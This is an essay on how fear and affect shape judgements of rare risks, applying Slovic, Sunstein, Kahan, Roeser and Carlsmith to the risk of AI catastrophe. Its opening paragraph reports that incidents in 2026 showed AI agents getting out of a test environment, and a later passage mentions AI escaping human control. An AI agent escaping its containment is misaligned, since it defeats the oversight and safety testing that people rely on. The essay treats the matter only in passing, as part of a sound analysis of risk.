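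People learn much less from practice about rare harms. If a vaccine causes a seizure in 1 child in 14,000, a doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has about a 70% chance of never having seen one. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 95%. She would probably feel just as calm at either rate.

AI researchers can find out within hours whether a model follows an instruction or cheats on a test, and within months whether they guessed correctly what the next model could do. Because of this feedback, their unease about a model's behavior may be worth taking seriously. But nobody gets this kind of feedback about extinction. Everyone alive today would have seen humanity survive every year so far, however high the risk had been. The incidents of 2026 showed researchers that AI agents can get out of a test environment, but not how often an escape would lead to mass death.

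### Are alarmed experts better informed?

Weber's three reasons why climate scientists are more alarmed (direct exposure, better information and more reliance on analysis) all apply to AI researchers to some extent.

Many researchers use new models before the public does, and direct exposure can change how a person feels. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had been thinking about AI risk for more than five years and expected language models to improve quickly, but trying the latest ones still made him more worried (*Predictable updating about AI risk*, 2023). However, he had been exposed to a capable chatbot, not to a catastrophe. Exposure can also make people calmer because, as Carlsmith points out, an ability that sounded frightening in advance can seem ordinary once it arrives.

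Better information helps, but it can still mislead. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay recalled that, from around 2018 to 2021, some people argued that AI progress would soon stall. They relied on OpenAI's claim that the computing power used to train AI was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, training a single model would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. According to the reader, the doubling time was really 6 to 10 months.

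Relying more on analysis does not make all AI researchers more alarmed. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that machine-learning researchers disagree about the risk largely because some trust abstract arguments and others want more direct evidence. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has comparable records for machines more intelligent than people.

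AI researchers also choose their jobs. People who already fear AI catastrophe are more likely to go into safety research, and people who find the technology exciting are more likely to build it. So safety researchers' alarm is partly a cause of their career rather than a result of what they learned in it, and the same is true of many developers' optimism. Some of this selection must also happen in climate science. Changes in people's views after they entered the field would be more informative, especially changes that did not suit their work.

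#### The toxicologists again

Experts' judgements of risk also involve feeling. Among the British toxicologists who rated tiny exposures to chemicals, Slovic and colleagues found a median correlation of −0.50 between how good a chemical seemed and how risky the exposure seemed, so a typical toxicologist's impressions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in judged risk. In a separate task, the toxicologists, like the public, tended to judge beneficial things as less risky. Those who did this most also tended to be those whose risk judgements followed their impressions most closely, which suggests that some experts consistently rely on affect more than others do.

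Some of the correlation may reflect knowledge. The researchers set the exposures relative to regulators' thresholds, so a toxicologist who thinks regulators are too relaxed about benzene could reasonably rate a tiny exposure to it as riskier than a tiny exposure to aspirin. Toxicologists also take better account of dose than the public does. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which experts' judgements of cancer risk depended on the dose, while members of the public were more likely to think that any exposure was quite risky.

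Researchers could run a similar test on AI experts by asking for quick good-or-bad ratings of several AI systems, then asking how risky each would be in a version too weak to do harm. If experts still rated the systems they disliked as riskier, affect would be the likely reason. The test would be just as useful for experts who are calm about AI, since someone who loves a technology may judge its risks too low.

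### Should governments respond to fear?

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, uses shark attacks to illustrate how neglecting probability can affect the law. In the summer of 2001, American news coverage of shark attacks caused a public outcry. A search of a news database found 940 references to them in one month, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had become more common. Officials eventually adopted new regulations.

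Some scholars defend the public's fears as a "rival rationality" that takes account of things experts overlook, such as whether a risk is voluntary or fair. Sunstein accepts that these things matter, but he thinks many disagreements with experts arise simply because the public neglects probability. In his view, treating a 1% chance almost like a 99% chance is a mistake whatever a person's values are. He therefore wants specialists and cost-benefit analysis to act as a check on legislators.

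He thinks governments can have reason to respond even to groundless fear, because frightened people suffer and may stop flying or opening their post. If information fails to reassure them, a cheap measure that does can, in his view, be justified. People who neglect probability can also be too calm, sometimes treating a real risk as zero. He thinks the government should then protect them even though they are not asking for it.

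Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He thinks it can then be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, as some of the Basel students did with side effects. AI catastrophe may be close to this situation. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk was above 10% soon after 2021, while the philosopher David Thorstad at one point put it at 0.00002%. The higher figure is at least 500,000 times the lower one, and Thorstad doubts that such estimates make sense. But a rule based only on worst cases would treat an absurd catastrophe the same as a plausible one. To use it, people must first decide which catastrophes are worth considering, and that requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

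#### Fear as an expression of values

The most serious objection to Sunstein is that he mistakes disagreements about values for factual errors. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that the fears he calls irrational express people's cultural values. If experts decide by cost-benefit analysis, they keep the public's idea of a good society out of the law along with the public's mistakes. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that cultural values influence experts' assessments too.

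The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) that emotion helps people perceive what a risk means in light of their values. For example, a woman may oppose nuclear power partly because she thinks it is wrong to leave dangerous waste to future generations. Telling her that those generations will probably find a way to deal with it does not answer her objection.

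Kahan and four colleagues tested whether people use emotion as a substitute for information by studying views of nanotechnology, which about 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about. Feelings about nanotechnology had more influence on perceived risk among people who already knew something about it. They also explained more of the differences in perceived risk among people who had just received information than among people who had not. If emotion were a substitute for information, it should have had less influence on people who knew more.

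Kahan accepts that this is not conclusive. Information could give people reasons that change both their feelings and their estimates of the risk, which would make the two match even if neither expressed a cultural value.

Values can determine which risks are acceptable but not how likely they are. Whether a future AI system would escape human control does not depend on a voter's idea of a good society. On Kahan's theory, people form beliefs about a danger partly to express their values, which makes public feeling weaker evidence about the danger itself. The disagreement between American liberals and conservatives over the risk of extinction from AI may be an example. Kahan does accept that emotions can be mistaken, that people can educate them, and that experts know more about the size of risks.

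#### Fear as moral perception

The philosopher Sabine Roeser makes a stronger claim than Kahan, who treats emotions as expressions of a person's values. She argues that emotions can help people see what is actually right or wrong about a risk. She opposes the view, described in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty Risk and Moral Emotions*, that reason gives people objective information and emotion only helps them survive. If a man is angry that a few AI companies are endangering his children without asking anyone's permission, on Roeser's view his anger may be a correct perception that the risk is unfair. An expected-loss calculation would miss that unfairness.

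Emotions can also misperceive. Disgust can make harmless food seem wrong to eat, and sympathy barely grows with the number of victims, so emotion may be least reliable about the largest disasters. Roeser can reply that eyesight makes mistakes too, and that people can reflect on their emotions and correct them. But to correct sympathy that is the same for one victim as for a million, people have to count the victims, so they cannot rely on emotion alone. Even if the father's anger is entirely accurate, it shows only that nobody should impose such a risk on his children without consent, not whether the risk is 10% or one in a million.

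### Carlsmith's argument about foreseeable fear

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to take the arguments seriously, but he felt little fear. When he thought about nuclear war, he pictured burning cities. When he asked someone at an Oxford research institute how to picture AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". At the time, he thought his lack of fear might be a sign that something was wrong with the arguments.

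He now gives it less weight, because people can also be slow to feel things they know for certain. Everyone knows they will die, but some feel it only when a doctor shows them a scan. He also quotes a comparison with someone in 1935 who calls the Second World War abstract because it has not happened yet.

His main argument concerns probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. In his example, she thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote, will be frighteningly intelligent. From a distance, she thinks that this would raise the chance of catastrophe only a little. But if she actually met such a model, she would be much more worried:

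| | Chance of catastrophe if GPT-6 is frighteningly intelligent | Chance if it is not | Overall estimate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she judges from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| As she would judge up close | 50% | 10% | 42% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she can foresee her reaction and trusts it, her estimate today should be 42%, not 18%.

Otherwise she could agree to bets that she will regret. Suppose someone offers to buy a ticket from her that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly intelligent. She thinks the ticket would then be worth $20, so she agrees to sell it for $30. When the model arrives, she thinks the ticket is worth $50, but she has to sell it for $30. (Nobody could collect after human extinction, so this is only an illustration.)

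Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built (5 ÷ 65). He realised that actually facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him far more than an 8% risk would. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

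The same reasoning applies to people who say they will worry about AI once something goes badly wrong. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious accident within five years, and that an accident would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 10%. His estimate today should then be at least 5%. More generally, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-10 chance that their estimate will one day be ten times as high. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%.

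People can still reasonably think they will probably become more worried. The woman in the example has an 80% chance of moving up from 42% to 50% and a 20% chance of dropping to 10%. The possible rise of 8 points and fall of 32 points balance, because 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to Carlsmith a similar case, in which passengers on a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% when they pass the place where there would have been a sign if there were no waterfall, but they cannot reasonably expect it to jump to 50%.

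#### When foreseeable fear should not count

The argument works only if the later estimate is better than the present one. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane. She should not raise her estimate now, because she will have learned nothing about the plane.

Carlsmith usually trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more. Research on fear gives some reason for caution, since Monat's volunteers became more afraid as an electric shock approached, although waiting had taught them nothing about how likely it was. A person who expects a future AI system to frighten her therefore has to ask how much of her fear would come from evidence and how much from having the system in front of her. Only the evidence should affect her estimate of the danger today. Likewise, if she expects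 advanced AI to seem less threatening once she has seen it, and she trusts that reaction, she should lower her estimate now.

The argument is also about whether a person's estimates are consistent, not whether they are correct. A man who puts the risk at 0.1% and expects to keep that estimate however capable AI becomes is consistent, but he may still be wrong. Carlsmith also warns against taking consistency too far. If an old estimate was a mistake, he thinks it is better to admit this than to keep the new one low just to look consistent.

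People's estimates can also vary with what is on their minds. Carlsmith writes that on some days he cannot see how AI could turn out well, and on others the story of a catastrophe seems suspiciously specific. A reader calculated that if someone reasons consistently, their estimate should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Grace suggested that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, how afraid someone feels on a given day is not new evidence about the danger.

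### May people who warn of AI catastrophe try to frighten the public?

Weber's advice to make global warming seem closer was meant to evoke visceral reactions. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein makes a similar suggestion about neglected disasters. He would direct people's attention to the worst case, using probability neglect to overcome their indifference, although he adds that overreaction can be a serious problem too. He had already pointed out in *Probability Neglect* that public-spirited people can use this technique to promote concern about problems that may not deserve it.

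Fear appeals may be unfair even though their average effect is modest. Slovic and colleagues consider a woman at high risk of breast cancer who is deciding whether to take a preventive drug. They predict that she will be more likely to take it if her doctor describes her risk as a number of women out of 100 instead of as a percentage, and they ask whether it is right to influence her in this way. One defence, from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, is that no way of presenting information is neutral, so the doctor may choose the one most likely to be good for the patient, as long as the patient makes the final decision.

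This defence is much weaker for AI catastrophe. The doctor's probability comes from data on many patients, and the patient can refuse the drug. People who warn of AI catastrophe rely on estimates that other informed people reject, and they often want laws that would bind everyone, including those who disagree.

It still seems legitimate to make a danger vivid if the aim is to help people understand it. Someone who hears that there is a 10% chance of human extinction may accept the figure without taking in what it means, as Carlsmith did for years. A description of what would be lost can help her take it in. It is harder to defend a message that works only because frightened people stop asking how likely the danger is. Campaigners could check for this by asking whether their message would be just as persuasive if the chance were one in a billion. If it would, the message is relying on fear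 where it should rely on evidence. Stating the estimate and admitting that experts disagree about it would help, though some frightened people will ignore both.

Fear itself also harms people, especially those who are already anxious. Carlsmith cautions that making catastrophe more vivid is not always useful, and that people also need to stay motivated and avoid depression.

The same standards should apply to reassurance. A company that advertises AI with pictures of happy families may make it seem safer without offering evidence that it is, as cigarette companies did with cowboys and waterfalls.
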